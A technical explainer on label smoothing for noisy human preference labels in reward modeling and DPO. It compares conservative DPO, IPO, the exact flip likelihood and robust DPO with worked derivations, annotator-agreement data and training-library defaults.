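# Label smoothing for noisy human preference labels

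## How models learn from comparisons, and why annotators disagree

Label smoothing changes the targets a classifier trains on. The trainer gives the recorded label a probability somewhat below 1, instead of exactly 1, and divides the remainder among the alternatives. The technique comes from image recognition, but developers of language models now also apply it to human judgments about which of two answers is better. These judgments are opinions, and a second person often disagrees.

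Human judgments about which of two answers is better shape much of how a chat assistant behaves. A language model first learns to predict text and then, usually, to imitate good answers that people have written. Developers then commonly train it on comparisons, because people find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. The two answers form a preference pair, with one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. The record usually doesn't include how sure the annotator was or whether anyone else would have agreed.

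### From a choice to a loss

A trainer needs some rule that connects the quality of two answers to the choice an annotator makes. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a number, its reward r, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

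Here σ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2.2 gives 90% and 5 gives 99.3%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

A reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer. Call the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's reward the margin, h. The model's probability for the choice that the annotator actually made is then σ(h), and fitting the model by maximum likelihood (making the observed choices as probable as possible) means minimizing the average of

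loss = −log σ(h).

This loss is 0.69 at h = 0, about 0.11 at h = 2.2 and 0.007 at h = 5. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from before this stage. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. According to *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), a β near zero puts all probability on the answer with the highest reward, and a very large β keeps the model at its reference.

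Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The method, DPO, starts from a known result about the model π that best trades reward against the penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, too expensive to estimate in practice. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward second term is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between them, so it cancels. What remains is a margin that the trainer can compute from log-probabilities:

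h = β · ( log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

DPO minimizes the same loss, −log σ(h), with this h. Some papers define h as the bracket alone and keep β outside, but including β in h lets one formula cover both methods. How much a given margin changes the model relative to the reference depends on β. With β = 1, reaching h = 2.2, a probability of 90%, requires the model to multiply the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by about 9 relative to the reference. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 3.5 billion, which is the product of many small changes over an answer several hundred words long.

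Each training step pushes h upward in proportion to 1 − σ(h), the probability the model assigns to the rejected answer being better. Pairs the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

### One label and an infinite margin

The gradient of −log σ(h) shrinks as the margin h grows but never reaches zero, so the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. This does no harm when a pair has many labels. If nine of ten annotators choose A, for example, their labels raise the reward difference and the tenth lowers it, and the two effects balance where σ equals 0.9, at a difference of log 9, or about 2.2. With only one label, there is no opposing label to limit the difference, so the best fit is an infinite margin in favor of whichever answer that annotator picked.

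*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons between the first and second options, but only one between the first and third. Under Bradley–Terry, the first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73. In the other 27% of cases, the third option's estimated reward grows without bound relative to the first's, and a model trained against that estimate learns to choose the third option despite its true reward of 0. The thousand comparisons between the first two options don't prevent this.

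*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the data record a preference as certain, the optimal DPO policy gives the rejected answer zero probability, however strong a penalty β sets. The data can record a preference as certain even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and with only one annotator the record is always unanimous.

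It is common to collect only one label per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI usually did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) so that they could label more comparisons.

Real networks do not reach infinite margins, because all pairs share the same weights, so the model cannot set each margin freely, and because trainers stop early. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, trained their reward models for a single pass over the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that reward models in practice underfit the data, which keeps the later policy closer to its reference, and that DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model. Their alternative, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) still lists DPO as prone to overfitting for the same reason. The logistic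 loss pushes margins toward infinity, but how far they grow depends on when the trainer stops and how much the pairs have in common.

### Slips, close calls and differences in values

A second annotator might have chosen differently for at least three reasons. Whether that pull is a problem, and which target is appropriate, depends on the reason.

An annotator may slip by skimming a long answer, missing a false statement or clicking the wrong button. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) defines a "deliberative reward" as the evaluation a person would give after processing all the relevant information, and treats the recorded label as a reading of that reward through limited attention. A slip is then a label that differs from the annotator's own considered judgment. Under the Bradley–Terry model, disagreement becomes rarer as the difference in reward between two answers grows, falling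 to about one label in 22,000 at a difference of 10. The model therefore cannot represent misclicks that occur at a fixed rate regardless of that difference.

In a close call, the two answers are about equally good, and a careful person could choose either. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's public preference data. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers respond with a question, one about the kind of running the user is interested in and the other about the kind of program. Across ten reward models, the average difference in reward between the two answers was 0.0027. Bradley–Terry handles this case well, since equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators have no preference and choose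 an answer only because the task requires it. In the data, this may look just like a close call.

The third reason is that people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that annotators diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs respectively. They read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing several causes per pair. Verbosity was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the two responses used 356 and 53 words to answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one valid reading for 20% and 22%. Annotators also disagreed about whether and how to refuse a request, mostly in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude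 that most disagreement reflects individual preference, not annotator error.

That conclusion needs some care. Their selection left out pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, which removed many of the close calls. They identified the causes by hand in samples of 100 pairs per dataset, and three of the authors who labeled 50 further pairs from each agreed only moderately on the causes (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their "errors" category, 14% and 24%, covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed and others judged unimportant, and the labels don't distinguish the two cases. Still, when verbosity is the leading cause of disagreement in a dataset, it is hard to attribute the disagreement to slips in recording a single correct answer.

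*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement in language processing, makes a similar distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that the way a developer aggregates legitimate disagreement determines which interpretations the learning system keeps. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each answer a single reward. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the model can at best reproduce the 60%, and the fitted reward then looks the same as it would if everyone were nearly indifferent.

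### How often annotators agree

The usual evidence that preference labels are unreliable is two agreement rates from 2022, which Wang and colleagues cite at the start of their analysis. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (± 1.5 points). Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so these rates are roughly a quarter and just under half of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

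The two companies chose their annotators differently. Anthropic's figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic judged workers mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were. It measured agreement only afterward and did not use it to filter workers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI selected labelers with a screening test. A separate group of OpenAI labelers, who produced none of the training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

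Agreement depends as much on the difficulty of the comparison as on the annotators. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the pairs, agreement rose to about 95%. Deference may explain some of that rise, but much of the original disagreement evidently disappeared when they reconsidered. The same team found that dropping low-confidence labels, or the workers who agreed least, generally did not improve the reward model, so labels that others would dispute still carried some information.

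Figures from 2025 and 2026 fall over much the same range:

- *TaP* (2025) reports agreement approaching 80% between human annotators on 300 sampled pairs.
- *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several media, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 (again 0 for chance, 1 for perfect). A small group of PhD students did the annotation, and the project discarded 15% of samples because they could not reach a consensus. A filter of that kind raises any agreement figure computed on what is left.
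- *SHARD* (2026) had three crowdworkers judge helpfulness on each of 50 pairs, with ties allowed, and reports a kappa of 0.48.

Zhang and colleagues report lower figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389. Raw percentages are not directly comparable with chance-corrected statistics, and the tasks differ too, so these numbers cannot show whether annotation has improved since 2022.

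*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently annotators repeat their own judgments. For the study, 87 people judged answers to their own past queries, written with and without access to their personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and a second verdict of "about the same" seems to count as a change of side. But differences between people cannot explain any of this inconsistency. If the figure is even roughly typical, mistakes and close calls are enough to produce the agreement rates in the published literature, and differences in taste add further disagreement.

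None of these rates is a flip rate, since close calls and differences in taste lower agreement without any label being wrong.

### Label smoothing in image recognition

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) to limit overconfidence, rather than to handle noisy labels, in a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. As with the preference loss, finite scores can't reach a target of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the correct class's score away from all the others. They thought this might make the network overfit, or make it so confident that it adapted poorly to further examples.

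To fix this, they mixed the label with a uniform distribution. With weight w on the uniform part and K classes, the correct class gets a target of 1 − w + w/K and every other class gets w/K. They used w = 0.1, which gives the correct photograph label 0.9001 and each of the other 999 labels 0.0001. Error on ImageNet, the standard test collection, fell modestly, by about 0.2 percentage points. They justified the method by its effect on the model's confidence, not as a remedy for mislabeled photographs.

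Label smoothing in image recognition spreads a weight w evenly over all classes, including the correct one, so with two classes w = 0.1 gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05. Work on preferences usually defines the smoothing rate α as the probability given to the rejected answer, as Wang and colleagues do. The image-recognition setting of w = 0.1 therefore corresponds to α = 0.05, not 0.1.

Müller and colleagues found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) that label smoothing limits a network's overconfidence and improves its calibration, the match between its predicted probabilities and how often it is right. They also found that networks trained this way made worse teachers in distillation, where a second network learns from the first one's output probabilities. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputed the distillation result and found the two methods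 compatible in most of its tests, with exceptions when there were very many classes or when some classes had few examples.

### A running example

Take an invented prompt with two answers, A and B. If every annotator read both with care, 90% would choose A and 10% would choose B, as a matter of taste. Recording is imperfect, and one label in ten comes out reversed at random. This is the noise model that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues analyze, with a flip rate ε of 0.1. The share of recorded labels in favor of A is then

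(1 − ε) × 0.9 + ε × 0.1 = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

The other 18% of labels favor B. Half of these (9% of all labels) were meant for A but reversed by accident, and the other half are sincere votes for B, so a label for B on this pair is as likely to be an accident as a real minority view.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the careful annotators' preferences imply a reward difference of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. A very large number of recorded labels would give log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.52. With a single hard label, the best-fitting difference is plus infinity 82% of the time and minus infinity 18% of the time. Smoothing at α = 0.1 would set the target for the recorded choice to 0.9, whichever answer it was. The trainer chooses α but usually doesn't know ε, which is a property of the data.

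Two recorded labels on this pair would agree 70.5% of the time, close to the rate among OpenAI's labelers. But a pair on which 82% of careful annotators prefer A, with no flipped labels, would produce labels in the same proportions, so a trainer could not distinguish the two cases by collecting more labels of this kind.

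## The case for one smoothing rate for every pair

A trainer who can't tell which labels are wrong can still lower the target for all of them by the same amount. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed this in 2023 as conservative DPO, or cDPO. As Ray Chowdhury and colleagues describe it, the proposal assumes random flips, meaning that every recorded label has the same probability ε, below one half, of reversing the true preference, whatever the prompt or annotator. Because each label is right with probability 1 − ε, the trainer sets the target to 1 − ε instead of 1, which makes the smoothing rate α equal to the flip rate ε.

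The idea also applies to reward models, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues trained theirs with exactly this loss. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, describe label smoothing as a standard way to reduce the effect of noisy labels and prevent overfitting in preference training, and add that trainers often set the rate by rule of thumb. Smoothing helps more with overfitting, since it rules out infinite margins by construction but has only a small effect on any individual wrong label.

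### The smoothed loss and its best margin

The usual loss for fitting a predicted probability to a target is the cross-entropy. With a target of 1 − α for the recorded choice and α for its reverse, it becomes

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(h) − α log σ(−h).

The first term is the plain loss on the pair as recorded, and the second is the plain loss on the same pair with the label reversed. Smoothing gives the same loss, on average, as flipping each label at random with probability α before every pass over the data, but without the randomness. It adds almost no computation, because both terms use the same margin.

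A short rearrangement makes the effect easier to see. Since σ(−h) = e^(−h) σ(h), log σ(−h) equals log σ(h) − h. Substituting this into the second term gives

loss = −log σ(h) + αh.

The smoothed loss is the plain loss plus αh, a term proportional to the margin h. With α = 0.1, this term raises the loss at h = 4 from almost zero (0.018) to 0.418. At h = −4 the term is negative, but it lowers the loss only from 4.02 to 3.62. The term is linear in h, so it doesn't change the curvature of the loss, which stays convex in h with a single minimum.

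The slope of the smoothed loss is α − σ(−h), which is zero when σ(−h) = α. The best margin is therefore

h* = log((1 − α)/α).

In DPO, where h includes the factor β, the difference in log-probability ratios at the best margin is h*/β.

| Smoothing rate α | Best margin h* | Probability of the recorded choice | Log-ratio difference at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 99% | 46 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 95% | 29 |
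| 0.1 | 2.20 | 90% | 22 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 80% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

A difference of 22 corresponds to the factor of 3.5 billion in the previous section's example. If the whole change were spread evenly over the 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of one answer, the factor would be about 1.08 per token. The limit is finite, but how tight it is depends on both β and α. Halving β doubles the log-ratio difference that the same smoothing rate allows.

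Smoothing also limits only the gap between the two answers. *DPO Trainer*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, notes that DPO typically widens this gap more by making the rejected answer less likely than by making the chosen one more likely. The smoothed loss contains no term for how likely either answer is on its own, so the gap can reach its optimum while both answers become less likely.

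### Where many labels settle

The best margin above is for a single label. When many labels bear on the same pair, they pull against each other, and smoothing shifts the balance. If a share p of the labels favors answer A, the average smoothed target for A is

p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α = p + α − 2pα.

Smoothing at rate α multiplies the preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2α. As long as α is below 0.5, smoothing makes the majority's preference on a pair look weaker but never reverses it. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, in which α may vary with the model's prediction.

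In the running example, flips have already cut the share for A from 90% to 82%. Smoothing at α = 0.1 lowers the target again, to 75.6%. The fitted reward difference is then 1.13, compared with 1.52 under the plain loss and 2.20 for the careful annotators. With this many labels, smoothing moves the estimate further from the preference the trainer wants to recover.

The weaker preferences also no longer satisfy Bradley–Terry. Suppose careful annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the two reward differences add up to 4.39, so annotators prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. After smoothing at α = 0.1, fitting each pair separately gives reward differences of 1.52 for A over B, 1.52 for B over C and 2.09 for A over C. No three rewards can produce these differences, because the first two add up to 3.03, so a reward model trained on all three pairs can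 only approximate them. Random flips distort the recorded preference rates in the same way, so using the plain loss on noisy labels does not avoid the problem.

### How smoothing changes each update

During training, each pair pushes the model with a weight equal to the negative slope of the loss, σ(−h) − α. Huang and colleagues write this weight as 1 − p − α, where p is the model's probability for the recorded choice. Under the plain loss, the weight is σ(−h). With α = 0.1, the two weights compare as follows:

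| Margin h | Plain loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (the model strongly favors the rejected answer) | 0.982 | 0.882 |
| 0 (the model favors neither) | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 4 (the model strongly favors the chosen answer) | 0.018 | −0.082 |

Smoothing subtracts 0.1 from every pair's weight, but the effect depends on the pair's margin. DPO usually starts with the model equal to its reference, so every margin is 0 and smoothing at first only slows learning by a fifth. On pairs where the model already agrees strongly with the label, the weight becomes negative, and training lowers the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one until the margin falls back to 2.20.

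A wrong label is most likely to appear in the first row. Suppose an annotator clicks the wrong button on an easy comparison, and the model has learned from other pairs that the rejected answer is much better. The plain loss gives this label nearly the maximum weight. Smoothing removes about a tenth of that weight, which stays above 0.88 however implausible the label becomes. Smoothing therefore limits how confidently the model agrees with labels, but it barely reduces the weight of a label that contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs.

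Using one smoothing rate for every pair is a weakness if the main concern is wrong labels. It matters less if the main concern is the infinite margin that a single label produces, because that problem arises on pairs where the model and the label agree.

### When a biased target helps

Even if no label is flipped, one label is a poor estimate of how a population of annotators would vote. Huang and colleagues analyze smoothing as a tradeoff between bias and variance in this estimate. With α = 0, the gradient is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over the labels an annotator might give, but it varies a lot from one label to the next. With α = 0.5, either label gives the same gradient, so it doesn't vary at all, but it carries no information about which answer is better.

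If 90% of annotators sincerely prefer A in a pair, and there are no recording errors, the ideal target for A is 0.9. A hard label sets the target to 1 nine times in ten and to 0 once in ten, which is correct on average but has a mean squared error of 0.09. Smoothing at α = 0.1 sets the target to 0.9 or 0.1 instead. This lowers the average to 0.82, which is too low, but it also reduces the mean squared error to 0.064, because the occasional minority label now gives a target closer to 0.9. By this measure, the best smoothing rate for a pair is 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that an annotator prefers A. The best rate is 0.18 here, 0 for a unanimous pair and 0.5 for an even split, so no single rate is best for every pair.

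The calculation's justification for smoothing every label doesn't depend on flips, so it would hold for close calls and differences in taste as well as for slips. But it treats each label in isolation, while a network learns from similar pairs together. If n independent labels bear on the same judgment, the random part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the bias from smoothing stays the same. In this example, the hard and smoothed targets are equally accurate at about five labels, and the hard target is more accurate when there are more.

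Pooling also weakens Mitchell's argument. If every careful annotator would agree on a large group of similar pairs, but 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the flipped labels keep the margin at 2.20 under the plain loss. A target of 0.9 prescribes the same margin. Adding smoothing at α = 0.1 lowers it to 1.52. One smoothing rate for every pair therefore makes most sense when the network comes close to memorizing pairs one at a time. Most preference pairs have only one label, but many are similar, and we can't tell from the loss formula how far a given network pools them.

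### The exact likelihood under random flips

If labels flip at a known rate ε, a trainer can write down the probability of each recorded label directly. An annotator's record favors A either because the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or because the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. Maximum likelihood then means minimizing

loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)].

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues start from this expression and derive cDPO as an approximation to it. The step uses Jensen's inequality, which for a curve like the logarithm, one that bends downward, states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applied here, it gives

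log[(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)] ≥ (1 − ε) log σ(h) + ε log σ(−h).

Changing the sign of both sides reverses the inequality and turns the right-hand side into the smoothed loss with α = ε, so the smoothed loss is never smaller than the exact loss. Both equal 0.69 at h = 0. With α = ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss is 0.42 and the exact loss is 0.12 at h = 4, while at h = −4 they are 3.62 and 2.17. The gap keeps growing in both directions because the smoothed loss has no upper limit and the exact loss for one label never exceeds −log ε, which is 2.30 here.

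An upper bound can reasonably replace the original loss when the two are close, but this one is close only near h = 0. Farther from zero, training on the two losses gives different results. The exact loss models the flips correctly, but for a single label it keeps falling as the margin grows. Its best margin is therefore infinite, as with the plain loss, so the overfitting problem remains.

The exact loss has a gradient weight of the same form as the smoothed one, σ(−h) minus a correction. In smoothing the correction is the constant α. In the exact loss it is the probability that this particular label is a flip, given the model's current margin:

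εσ(−h) / [(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)].

With ε = 0.1 the values are these.

| Margin h | Probability that the label is a flip | Weight in the exact loss | Weight in the smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.858 | 0.124 | 0.882 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.016 | −0.082 |

Smoothing assumes every label has a 0.1 probability of being flipped, which is right when the model has no information about the pair. The exact loss revises that probability as the model learns. It still gives mildly surprising labels a lot of weight, peaking at 0.5 near h = −1.1. At h = −4, the label is probably an error and has lost most of its weight. At h = −8, the weight is 0.003.

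With enough labels, the exact loss also recovers the careful annotators' preference. In the running example, it corrects the recorded share of 82% to 90%, the preference that would produce 82% after flips at ε = 0.1. Smoothing instead lowers the recorded share to 75.6%.

The exact loss looks better than smoothing on every count except the infinite margin, but its correction depends on the model being roughly right. If an early mistake has left the model at h = −4 on a pair that the annotator labeled correctly, the exact loss gives only a small gradient toward the correct label, while the gradient from smoothing is close to its maximum. The exact loss is also not convex in h, and it flattens out at large negative margins, where training can stall.

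The methods also err in different directions when the trainer misjudges ε. If all the votes behind the 82% in the example were sincere, a trainer who assumed a 10% flip rate and used the exact loss would infer a 90% preference when the true preference is 82%. With a recorded share above 90%, the best fit would be infinite even with unlimited labels. Smoothing at the wrong rate still leaves an estimate that is too close to indifference. Smoothing is "conservative" in this sense, as Mitchell's name for it suggests, and a trainer without a good estimate of ε may prefer that kind of error.

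An early example of preference learning with deep networks used the exact form. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison. Instead of using the Bradley–Terry probability directly, the researchers assumed "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random". A random response matches the true preference half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%:

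0.9σ(h) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95σ(h) + 0.05σ(−h).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random, which is ε = 0.05 in the notation used here. It applies this adjustment to the predicted probability inside the logarithm, so it is not label smoothing. The paper's reason is that humans err at a constant rate, which Bradley–Terry alone cannot represent. It lists the adjustment among several changes that helped in early experiments.

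They dealt with overconfidence separately. For each reward predictor, they held out some of the comparisons and adjusted a penalty on the network's weights to keep the loss on those comparisons at 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. They also let people mark two clips as equally good, and recorded a 50–50 target for those pairs. This also softens the target, but only for the specific pairs that a person judged equal.

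### The link to IPO

*C2-DPO* (2025) lists both cDPO and IPO among the extensions and successors of DPO. Both methods give each pair a finite target margin, but IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, does so with a squared loss instead of label smoothing.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace DPO's infinite margins to the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which DPO in effect applies to a preference probability q. Raising q from 50% to 90% increases the log-odds by 2.2, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases them by 2.3, so a small increase in a near-certain preference can count about as much as a large increase in a contested one. At q = 1 the log-odds are infinite. IPO optimizes q itself, which can't exceed 1. Smoothing keeps the log-odds but first moves every q into the range from α to 1 − α, so at α = 0.1 the log-odds stay between −2.2 and 2.2.

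The IPO target comes from counting each pair in both orders. In the margin notation used here, their loss asks for h = 1 when the preferred answer comes first and for 0 when it comes second, where reversing the order also changes the sign of h. The sum of the two squared errors is

(h − 1)² + (−h − 0)² = 2(h − ½)² + ½,

which is lowest at h = ½. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write the loss directly as the squared distance of the margin from ½. Setting log((1 − α)/α) equal to ½ gives α = 0.378. IPO therefore aims at the same margin as smoothing with a target of about 62 to 38, far softer than the 90 to 10 that people commonly use.

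The two methods would also reach almost the same margin when a pair has several labels, however those labels are split. If there are only two possible answers and a share p of the labels are for A, IPO's best margin is p − ½. At p = 0.82 this is 0.32, and smoothing at α = 0.378 gives 0.316. At p = ½ both are 0.

Whether IPO is stricter than label smoothing depends on β. With β = 0.1, IPO's target is a log-ratio difference of 5, compared with 22 for smoothing at α = 0.1. Lowering IPO's β to about 0.023 would raise its target to 22. Comparing the two methods at the same β therefore mostly measures how strict their targets are.

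IPO's squared loss pushes harder the further the margin h is from its target. Its weight, 2(½ − h), grows ninefold between h = 0 and h = −4, from 1 to 9. The cDPO weight at α = 0.378 grows about fivefold between the same points, from 0.12 to 0.60, and can't exceed 0.62. A label that is very implausible under the model therefore has more influence in IPO than in cDPO, relative to a label on a pair with h = 0. IPO also pushes margins above its target back down more strongly than cDPO does.

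Tang, Guo and colleagues place DPO, IPO and SLiC in one family of convex losses, and argue that the shape of the loss determines how training keeps the model close to its reference. SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − h), which stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1 but doesn't shrink larger margins. The smoothed loss is also convex. It behaves like the plain loss at negative margins, and at large positive margins it shrinks the margin as IPO does, but less strongly.

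A software implementation can break the correspondence between IPO's target and α. An earlier edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* states that its IPO loss averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, whereas DPO sums them. With averaging, the target applies to the per-token average rather than the whole answer, so an α of 0.38 no longer describes it.

### The setting in training libraries

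Most people who train models encounter label smoothing as a library parameter that is off by default. PyTorch's torchtune sets it to 0 and β to 0.1 in `DPOLoss`, and bases its implementation on TRL's. ModelScope's `trinity.algorithm.policy_loss_fn.dpo_loss` module uses the same defaults.

Torchtune describes the smoothing rate as a way to encode uncertainty about the labels, while EasyDeL describes it as a guard against overconfidence. Someone following the first description would try to estimate how often annotators make mistakes. Someone following the second should instead try several rates and check how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which might lead to a different value.

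TRL has changed the meaning of its `label_smoothing` setting. One early version of the Hugging Face documentation listed cDPO as a separate loss that users selected by name. In another, passing any `label_smoothing` value between 0 and 0.5 switched on cDPO, and the value represented the probability that a label was noisy.

In August 2026, when the latest stable release was 1.10.0, Hugging Face's documentation for the development version no longer mentioned cDPO. It described label_smoothing as a parameter of two other losses. For Robust DPO (rDPO), which corrects the loss for flipped labels, the documentation defined label_smoothing as the probability that a label is flipped and gave 0.1 as a typical value. For EXO, which has a different objective, it recommended 0.001. The default loss was still plain DPO, with label_smoothing at 0.0 and β at 0.1. The configuration also had a separate label_smoothing_factor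 from the library's general-purpose trainer, which also defaulted to 0.0.

The change matters to anyone reusing an old recipe. For a pair with a margin of 4, cDPO with a smoothing rate of 0.1 gives a gradient weight of −0.082, which reduces the margin. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' gradient formula for rDPO gives the same pair a weight of +0.143, which increases the margin. Someone who sets label_smoothing to 0.1 but keeps the default loss cannot tell from the current documentation whether the setting has any effect.

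## The case for correcting the loss instead

Random flips pull recorded preferences toward an even split, and label smoothing pulls them further in the same direction. A trainer who knows how often labels flip could instead adjust the loss to cancel the effect of the flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose such a loss, called robust DPO (rDPO), as an alternative to cDPO.

### Softening the same labels twice

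In the running example, flips reduce the preference for A from 0.90 to 0.82, and smoothing at α = 0.1 then reduces it to 0.756. Each step moves the preference closer to one half. Flips multiply its distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, and smoothing multiplies that distance by 1 − 2α.

The two steps together act like one step at a rate of ε + α − 2εα, or 0.18 here. If α is set equal to ε, as Mitchell advises, smoothing a dataset with 10% flips gives the same loss, on average, as running plain DPO on a dataset with 18% flips.

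Lowering β can't undo this, because strong preferences lose proportionally more than weak ones. After flips and smoothing at 0.1 each, the reward difference for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.26, which is 63% of its original value, while for a 99% preference it falls from 4.60 to 1.47, or 32%.

The objection applies only when flipped labels have made the preference look weaker than it is. If every vote behind the 82% reflected what the annotator really preferred, rDPO would overstate the preference, just as the exact likelihood does.

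### Deriving the corrected loss

Write L(h) = −log σ(h) for the plain loss, and let h be the margin in favor of the answer the annotator really preferred. The trainer wants a corrected loss C whose average over possible flips equals L. If the label survives, the trainer computes C(h), and if it flips, C(−h). The requirement is therefore

(1 − ε)C(h) + εC(−h) = L(h).

This has to hold at every margin, including −h:

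(1 − ε)C(−h) + εC(h) = L(−h).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates C(−h). The left side becomes (1 − 2ε)C(h), because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. The result is the rDPO loss:

C(h) = [(1 − ε)L(h) − εL(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

Apart from the division, it differs from the smoothed loss only in the minus sign. At ε = 0.1, the recorded choice gets a target of 1.125 and the other answer a target of −0.125. These are not probabilities, but their average over many labels can be. In the running example, the average target for A is

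0.82 × 1.125 − 0.18 × 0.125 = 0.90,

which is the careful annotators' preference, and the fitted reward difference returns to 2.20. The same formula works for a reward model, with the reward difference as h.

The construction is older than DPO. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived it for binary classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), where each class can have its own flip rate. The first author, Nagarajan Natarajan, later co-wrote the rDPO paper.

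Ray Chowdhury and colleagues criticize both cDPO and the exact likelihood under random flips because neither loss equals the clean DPO loss on average. This criticism is much more serious for cDPO, because the exact likelihood still has its minimum in the right place when there are many labels.

### How the correction changes each update

Because L(−h) = L(h) + h, the rDPO loss simplifies to

C(h) = −log σ(h) − εh/(1 − 2ε).

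rDPO subtracts a multiple of the margin h from the plain loss, whereas smoothing adds one, so rDPO is in effect smoothing with a negative rate, α = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which is −0.125 at ε = 0.1. The extra term is linear in h, so the loss stays convex, as Natarajan and colleagues show for any loss whose curvature is the same for both labels. The loss from the exact likelihood is not convex.

Each pair's gradient weight rises by the same constant, ε/(1 − 2ε). With α = ε = 0.1, the weights are as follows:

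| Margin h | Plain loss | Smoothed loss | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 1.107 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 |

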